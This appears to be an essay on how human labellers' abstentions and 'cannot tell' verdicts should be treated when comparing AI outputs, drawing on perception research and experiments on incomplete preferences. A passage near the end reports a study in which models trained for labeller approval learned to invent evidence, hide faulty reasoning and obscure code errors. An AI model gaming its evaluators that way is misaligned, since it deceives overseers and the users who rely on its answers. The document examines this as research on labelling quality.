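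Showing a pair twice, with the outputs' positions swapped the second time, can distinguish a habit of guessing one position from noise. A labeller with a sensitivity of 1 and boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, who can abstain, will name opposite winners on about 18 per cent of repeated pairs even if she doesn't favour either position. In half of these reversals she will choose the first position both times, and in half the second. If she must choose, and guesses "first" on 80 per cent of the pairs she is undecided about, she will choose the first position both times on about 26 per cent of pairs and the second both times on about 13 per cent. The imbalance between the two kinds of reversal is a better sign of a guessing habit than the total number of reversals.

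A labeller can pass these consistency checks while judging the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeated questions can't detect a labeller whose interpretation of the criteria differs from others' but never changes. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "detailed" will choose the long wrong answer about warfarin every time, whichever order the outputs appear in.

### Whether to remove people who abstain often

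A developer has reasons to remove labellers who abstain often. It may be paying for their abstentions, and some of these labellers may press "cannot tell" to avoid reading the outputs.

Removing labellers based on their abstention rate alone would exclude good ones along with bad ones. In Zhong and colleagues' tweet experiment, the two most frequent abstainers had the best and the worst selective accuracy.

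Removing careful labellers can also remove the only warning that a pair is a trap. The earlier example, in which a quarter of the pairs are traps, can be extended to a large crowd of non-experts who are as accurate as before when they answer. Half of them never abstain, while the careful half abstains on 80 per cent of traps and 10 per cent of ordinary pairs, or 27.5 per cent of all pairs. The careful labellers are right on 79 per cent of the pairs they answer, compared with 67 per cent for the others.

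A majority vote is right on only 75 per cent of pairs, whether or not the developer removes the careful half. But 40 per cent of the whole crowd abstains on a trap, compared with 5 per cent on an ordinary pair. The developer could send the pairs with many abstentions to a pharmacist who is right 95 per cent of the time, which would raise overall accuracy to about 99 per cent. If it had removed the careful half, it would have had no way to identify those pairs. With only three or four labellers for each pair, abstentions would be a much less reliable sign of a trap.

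This benefit depends on careful people noticing when a pair is misleading. The students Koriat and Goldsmith tested often failed to notice deceptive questions, and if labellers are similar, they will abstain on pairs that seem hard but not on misleading ones. A developer can use planted errors to test whether its own labellers notice misleading pairs before deciding what to do with their abstentions.

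Removing a labeller is easier to justify when several checks support it. If she abstains as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, and her guesses after abstaining are as accurate as her other verdicts, her abstentions add cost without removing mistakes. Even then, she may be overcautious rather than lazy, and it would be cheaper to explain when to abstain, or reduce the penalty for mistakes, than to replace her. People do adjust to penalties. Koriat and Goldsmith's students had an average confidence threshold for answering of 0.61 when the penalty for a wrong answer equalled the reward for a right one, and 0.84 when it was ten times the reward.

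Koriat and Goldsmith (1998) ask whether test scores should reflect differences in people's monitoring and willingness to answer at all. An examiner who wants to measure only what students know has good reason to exclude both. A developer should care about monitoring, because a labeller who can identify her own mistakes is more useful than one who knows as much but can't. The developer has less reason to care about willingness to answer, which instructions and pay can partly control. An abstention rate depends on knowledge, monitoring and willingness to answer together, so it is a poor basis for deciding which labellers to keep.

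A removal rule would also encourage the remaining labellers to guess, just as paying nothing for "unsure" does, so the abstention rate could fall without anyone getting better at the task.

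## Where the comparison with perception fails

Perception researchers can calculate how often a person with a given sensitivity and undecided zone will be right, wrong or undecided. Applied to weights, the calculation makes six assumptions:

- Both items lie on a single scale, such as heaviness.
- The researcher can measure the difference without asking the observer.
- The observer's errors scatter around the true difference.
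- A comparison is hard because the difference is small.
- The observer has all the evidence once she has lifted both weights.
- Nobody picked the weights for how heavy they feel.

AI outputs can break every one of these assumptions, and each failure gives "cannot tell" a different meaning.

### One scale

Suppose a labeller compares two correct answers about a painkiller, giving A 8 points for precision and 4 for usefulness, and B 5 and 7. If precision has a weight of w and usefulness has a weight of 1 − w, A scores 4 + 4w and B scores 7 − 2w, so A is ahead when w is above 0.5. A labeller who is certain that the two qualities count equally will find the answers exactly equal. A labeller who thinks any value of w from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable can't rank them, because A wins under some of those values and B under others.

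The small-improvement test can distinguish these two labellers. If A gains 0.2 points on both qualities, it is ahead whenever w is above 0.47. The first labeller now prefers A, but the second still can't choose, because B is still ahead at weights between 0.4 and 0.47. She will prefer A only once the improvement exceeds 0.6 points. A labeller who considered A and B equally good would prefer even a slightly improved A to B, so one who still can't choose after a small improvement didn't consider them equal.

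According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Joseph Raz used this reasoning to compare a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career doesn't make it seem better than the musical one. R. Duncan Luce had published a version of this reasoning about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

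The test can give a false result when people don't notice small differences. Someone who likes one lump of sugar in her coffee can't taste an extra hundredth of a lump, but 400 such additions make five lumps. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preference that allows for this. Suppose a labeller judges outputs on a single scale but notices only differences of more than 1 point, and A is worth 0, B 0.8 and an improved A 1.2. She can tell that the improved A is better than the original, but she can't tell either version from B. The test would suggest that she has no single scale, although she does.

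If the labeller notices every difference above 1 point, improving A by more than 2 points avoids the problem. B can be at most 1 point above A, or she would have chosen it, so the improved A must be more than 1 point above B. Real impressions vary from one occasion to the next, so a researcher also needs repeated comparisons.

Even with this control, the test shows only that the options weren't equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other explanations. The options may have a ranking that the person doesn't know, or "better" may be vague, with no precise meaning in borderline cases. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that the test can't distinguish this vagueness from true incomparability. Chang, who gave the argument its name, proposes that two such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

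A developer needs to know which explanation applies because the remedies differ. If a labeller can't choose between the warfarin answers, a small improvement to A, such as adding a pharmacy's telephone number, won't help her choose, but telling her which answer is correct will. If she can't choose because "helpful" is vague, she needs clearer instructions. If she understands both answers and the instructions and still can't choose, "cannot tell" may be the most accurate verdict anyone could give.

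### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists call a person's preferences incomplete if she can't rank some pairs of options, even as equal. One theory, which goes back to Robert Aumann, represents such a person as having several ways of valuing outcomes, like the labeller with several reasonable weights. Another, by Truman Bewley, represents her as having several estimates of how likely the outcomes are. In both theories, she prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of her valuations or estimates.

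Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) tested this in *Are preferences complete?* by letting people postpone a choice. According to Danan's *Dissertation Abstract* (2005), participants came to two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains, either committing in the first session or waiting until the second. The researchers also checked whether people would still wait if committing immediately earned slightly more, since someone who was merely indifferent should take the extra money. The results suggested that preferences were significantly incomplete.

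Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that this interpretation assumes people postpone a choice because they are undecided, when they may just like to keep their options open. Their own experiment is closer to a small-improvement test. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn had an unknown proportion of winning balls. The other had a known proportion, which fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of 5 percentage points over the 21 rows of a list. In each row, participants could choose an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random draw chose for them.

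A person with a single estimate of the unknown urn should be indifferent in at most one row, because the known urn gets better or worse from one row to the next. But of the 35 participants analysed, 48 per cent said they were indifferent in two or more rows, and more than 35 per cent in at least three. The researchers excluded the other 20 participants for making an obviously inferior choice in the first or last row, but report similar results with everyone included.

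To check whether people were overlooking small differences, the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50. This time, 90 per cent of the participants in the analysis said they were indifferent at most once. That is good evidence that people don't generally overlook 5-point steps. But €7.50 is the average value of a 50 per cent chance of €15, so participants could have settled this comparison with simple arithmetic.

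A third experiment raised the unknown urn's prize from €15 to €20. Suppose someone thinks her chance with that urn is between 33 and 47 per cent. With equal prizes, she can't rank it against known chances of 35, 40 or 45 per cent. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the larger prize changes the range to 33 × 20/15 to 47 × 20/15, or 44 to 63 per cent. She should now be undecided at known chances of 45, 50, 55 and 60 per cent. As predicted, significantly more participants chose "indifferent" at 55 and 60 per cent than in the first experiment. Participants also chose it slightly more often overall, but that difference could have been due to chance.

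The option combined "equal" with "cannot tell". Cettolin and Riedl separated the two by looking at how often people chose it across graded comparisons. A labelling project with only a tie button could do something similar by showing several versions of one output, each slightly better than the last. If a labeller chooses "tie" across a wide range of versions, she probably doesn't consider them all equal.

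Some people may also have wanted a random draw for its own sake. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), again finds that about half the participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and rules out intransitive indifference, the problem Luce described, as the explanation. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports a more recent experiment and attributes deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

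Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, avoided this problem by offering separate answers for "exactly the same" and "I don't know". They recruited 639 people through Prolific to compare gambles whose payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They estimated each person's preferences from her answers and used the estimate to choose a gamble for her, instead of paying her for the gambles she picked. "Don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so people had a reason to use them when unsure.

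In this experiment, 39 per cent of people answered "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. When the same people had to choose between the same gambles, without the two extra options, 4.0 per cent of their choices were inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When they could decline to choose, 1.7 per cent of their strict preferences were inconsistent. In a similar comparison with real goods, Gerasimou, Tejiščák and their co-authors found that people chose more consistently when they could defer a choice for a small fee.

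Removing the hardest comparisons would make almost anyone's remaining choices more consistent, so these results don't show that the option to decline improved people's judgement. Also, only 29 per cent of the inconsistencies under forced choice involved a comparison that the same person had called equal or answered with "I don't know" when given the option.

People also reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free to decline. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal incompleteness that people aren't aware of, which would mean that 98 per cent of people have incomplete preferences. But at a 14 per cent reversal rate, noise alone would make nearly everyone reverse at least once in more than 40 comparisons. More convincingly, people tended to reverse themselves on the same pairs where others answered "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83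 and 0.80 across two sets of gambles. A few abstentions on a pair of AI outputs may likewise be a sign that other labellers' verdicts on it are unstable. Abstentions would be less useful on the warfarin pair if fluency led the other labellers to the same wrong verdict every time.

### An independent measure

A researcher can check which of two weights is heavier by putting both on a scale. A drug reference could be used to check the warfarin answers in the same way, but a developer that had such a reference for every question would have little need for labellers' opinions about facts. There is no equivalent reference for checking which of two poems is better.

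Without an independent measure, researchers need another definition of error. Guerdan and colleagues divide the variation in people's ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention and the effects of forcing one answer when several seem reasonable. In their model, a rater makes an error when she departs from the answers she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. This definition is sensible for judging whether a remark is toxic, but under it a labeller who carefully and consistently endorsed the wrong answer to the warfarin question would have made no error.

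A developer also cannot know whether a particular "cannot tell" was justified caution or unnecessary hesitation. Nielsen and Rigotti had the same difficulty, since nobody has a separate record of which gambles a person is truly unable to rank. They therefore built comparisons for which they knew what people ought to say. When both gambles were identical, 93 per cent of people answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1 per cent answered "I don't know".

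Another 200 people compared gambles with some of the payments hidden. One gamble paid $14 or x dollars and the other paid $14 or y dollars, and people knew only that x and y were different amounts between $0 and $20. This time, 36 per cent answered "I don't know". When the hidden amount was the same in both gambles and one of the known amounts was higher, 94 per cent named a winner, so missing information alone didn't stop most people from choosing. A labelling project could hide a fact that decides a comparison, such as the name of the medicine, and see who still picks a winner.

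However, 51 per cent of people answered "exactly the same" for the gambles with x and y, although they knew that the amounts differed. They may have reasoned that either amount was equally likely to be the larger, which made the gambles equally attractive. A labeller who has no idea which warfarin answer is right could reason the same way and vote for a tie, even if a "cannot tell" button is available. The instructions therefore have to explain that a tie means the outputs are equally good, and that a labeller who lacks the knowledge to compare them should press "cannot tell".

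### Errors centred on the truth

The comparison with perception fails most seriously when labellers' errors all go in the same direction. In the usual perception model, an observer's judgements of two weights vary randomly around an average that favours the heavier one, so repeated judgements show which weight is heavier.

Suppose a labeller compares the short, correct warfarin answer with the long, wrong one. She doesn't know the medicine, and fluency moves her perceived difference to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If D is how far ahead the correct answer seems, its mean is −1 and its standard deviation is still 1.41. When she has to choose, her chance of being right is

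P(D > 0) = Φ(−1/1.41) = 0.24

With boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, she chooses the correct answer only if D is above 0.5:

P(right) = Φ(−1.5/1.41) = 0.14

P(wrong) = Φ(0.5/1.41) = 0.64

She is undecided the remaining 22 per cent of the time. Her accuracy among the answers she gives is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.64), or 18 per cent. A more cautious labeller does even worse:

| Boundaries | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Selective accuracy |
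|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 24% | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 14% | 22% | 64% | 18% |
| −1 and 1 | 8% | 42% | 50% | 14% |

Abstention removes the impressions closest to zero, which in this case are the labeller's most accurate. If the labeller with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 had to follow her faint impressions on the pairs she skipped, she would be right 44 per cent of the time. Her strong impressions are mostly wrong because they mostly favour the fluent answer. When an observer's average impression favours the right item, abstention removes the least accurate impressions instead.

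More labellers make the result worse too. If five people independently have a 24 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.24³ × 0.76² + 5 × 0.24⁴ × 0.76 + 0.24⁵ = 0.09

The majority of the five labellers is right only 9 per cent of the time because fluency pulls them all in the same direction, even though their random errors are independent. If all five can abstain, with boundaries at −1 and 1, the correct answer gets more votes than the wrong one only about 4 per cent of the time. The vote is tied about 9 per cent of the time, and the wrong answer wins the rest.

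Abstentions give little warning that labellers favour the wrong answer. With the same boundaries, at −0.5 and 0.5, a labeller who knows nothing has an average impression of 1 in favour of the wrong answer and is undecided 22 per cent of the time. The rate is the same for a labeller whose knowledge outweighs fluency by 1, giving her an average impression of 1 in favour of the right answer. If a labeller has a vague memory that blood thinners and painkillers don't mix, just strong enough to cancel the pull of fluency, her average impression is zero and she is undecided 28 per cent of the time. On this kind of pair, "cannot tell" is therefore most common among labellers with partial knowledge.

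The size of the effect depends on the shift, which is assumed to be 1 for illustration. But symmetrical boundaries reduce selective accuracy for any shift towards the wrong answer. Experiments have shown that fluent or assertive errors can mislead non-experts, but not how often the shift is this large on ordinary pairs.

A labeller can avoid the trap by ignoring her impression of the two answers. She may see that the question is about medicines, which she knows nothing about, and abstain however convincing one answer seems. An observer comparing weights has no equivalent reason to abstain. Project rules can encourage this kind of abstention. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, for example, labellers skipped requests for medical advice. A "cannot tell" given for this reason is much more useful than one based on a faint impression, but labellers can give it only if they recognise which subjects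 they can't judge.

### Hard comparisons with large differences

Two weights are hard to compare when they are nearly the same, but the similarity of two texts doesn't determine how hard it is to judge which is better. If one answer says that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe together and another says they are not, the texts may differ by only one word but differ greatly in quality. A non-expert can see exactly where they differ and still not know which is better.

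Nielsen and Rigotti found that people answered "I don't know" for pairs of gambles that were, on average, further apart than the pairs they called "exactly the same". They measured distance by treating a gamble's two payments as coordinates on a graph. In one set of gambles, the average distance was 6.32 for "I don't know" and 4.72 for "exactly the same". In the other set, it was 9.20 and 5.96.

A person could consider two gambles close in value even if they are far apart on the graph, such as one that pays $14 or $2 and another that pays $5 or $19. So people weren't necessarily undecided about gambles of very different value. The result could also fit the perception model if impressions vary more when two items are less alike. Still, the finding shows that people can be undecided because they have to trade one large advantage against another, and that they distinguish this from finding two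 things the same.

Complexity had a larger effect. When Nielsen and Rigotti wrote some payments as complicated formulas with unknown amounts, about half of people answered "I don't know" to each comparison. In that version, 76 per cent of people gave that answer at least once, compared with 39 per cent in the main experiment. Because the formulas combined difficult arithmetic with missing information, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Two long AI answers are often both hard to work through and missing information.

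A developer therefore can't treat "cannot tell" as evidence that two outputs are close in quality. Arena data support this, since a question's difficulty and subjectivity help to predict draws.

### Evidence beyond the two outputs

Someone comparing two weights gets all the evidence she needs by lifting them, but a labeller who reads two answers may still lack the fact that decides between them. She can look it up or run a program, so "cannot tell" may only mean that she hasn't checked yet. The same labeller might abstain after three minutes but answer after ten, with no change in her ability.

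The checks people choose can also be too easy. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed its two simplest tests (0.59) than with whether it was fully correct (0.49). A labeller who runs only simple tests will approve a program that passes them but would fail harder ones, and will have no doubts about it.

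Response times might help separate honest indecision from low effort. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants took an average of 8.8 seconds to name a preferred gamble, 9.7 to call two gambles the same and 10.5 to answer "I don't know". The difference between the first and last figures was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076), but people who used "I don't know" as a shortcut would probably have been faster. In a labelling project, a very quick "cannot tell" could mean the labeller skipped the reading, or saw at once that the subject was outside her knowledge. Asking her which fact she would need to decide could distinguish the two.

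Letting people return to an item would also help. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's participants could postpone a choice, whereas labellers usually have to give a verdict straight away. A "not yet" button would separate labellers who need more time from those who don't expect more time to help.

### Outputs selected for approval

Labellers' verdicts change AI outputs, because developers train models to produce what labellers approve of, whereas observers' judgements of a weight don't change how heavy it is.

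Wen and colleagues asked labellers how the trained models had misled them. On the reading task, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, make consistent but untrue arguments and hide faulty reasoning about causes. On the programming task, their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Current models may behave differently, but the study shows that training for approval can remove the signs labellers use to detect mistakes.

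Removing these signs also affects abstention. In a simple model, a labeller's impression of an answer is the sum of how correct and how fluent it seems. If she is undecided because two answers give her the same overall impression, she must have seen more evidence of correctness in the less fluent one. Treating her "cannot tell" as a tie would let fluency offset that evidence.

Training the model can also make old measurements of a labeller's boundaries misleading. Once wrong answers become more convincing, the same boundaries may produce fewer abstentions and more errors. A developer therefore needs new test pairs from each new model, whereas a perception researcher can reuse the same physical weights for years.

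### What can be said for the comparison

This list of failures may make perception sound simpler than it is. A line's orientation can change how long it looks, stimuli can differ in several ways at once, and boundaries move with practice and instructions. Perception researchers have models for all of this. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* allows the relationship between physical and perceived size to vary between two items that also differ in some other respect. Fluency could be treated as the same kind of illusion. The warfarin calculation did this without changing the mathematics.

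This is a strong defence of the model, but a weaker defence of using it without known answers. To measure an illusion of length, a researcher can extend one line until the observer finds both equally long, then compare them with a ruler. That length is the point of subjective equality, and its distance from true equality is the size of the illusion. A developer could measure the effect of fluency in a similar way, by writing a wrong answer at several levels of polish and finding the level at which labellers choose it as often as a plain, correct one. This would be worth doing, but it requires answers that someone has already checked, and it measures the effect only for that kind of question and labeller. It doesn't show which of two unchecked answers is benefiting from polish. Swapping the outputs' positions doesn't show this either, because each answer is equally fluent in both positions.

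The comparison with perception works best when the developer wants to know how an output seems to people. When native speakers compare two synthetic voices for naturalness, their impressions are what the developer wants to measure, so there is no separate fact against which the average impression could be wrong. The same is largely true of tone and of the attractiveness of pictures. Listeners may still have no common scale for weighing clarity against liveliness, but an answer of "cannot tell" is unlikely to hide a dangerous mistake.

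Several lessons from perception also apply to factual questions. Order effects and guessing habits don't depend on what people are comparing, so it still makes sense to vary the positions of outputs and record indecision separately. Labellers' sensitivity to differences between outputs is also still distinct from their willingness to answer.

The lessons that depend on errors centring on the truth don't reliably carry over to AI outputs. When people compare weights, a cautious observer's definite answers are usually more accurate, a larger group gives a better verdict, and an undecided answer suggests a small difference. The first two may also hold for AI outputs when non-experts can check the answers. But on a question like the one about warfarin, greater caution and more labellers can make the wrong answer look more certain, so a developer has to find out which kind of question it is asking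 before deciding how to use the abstentions.
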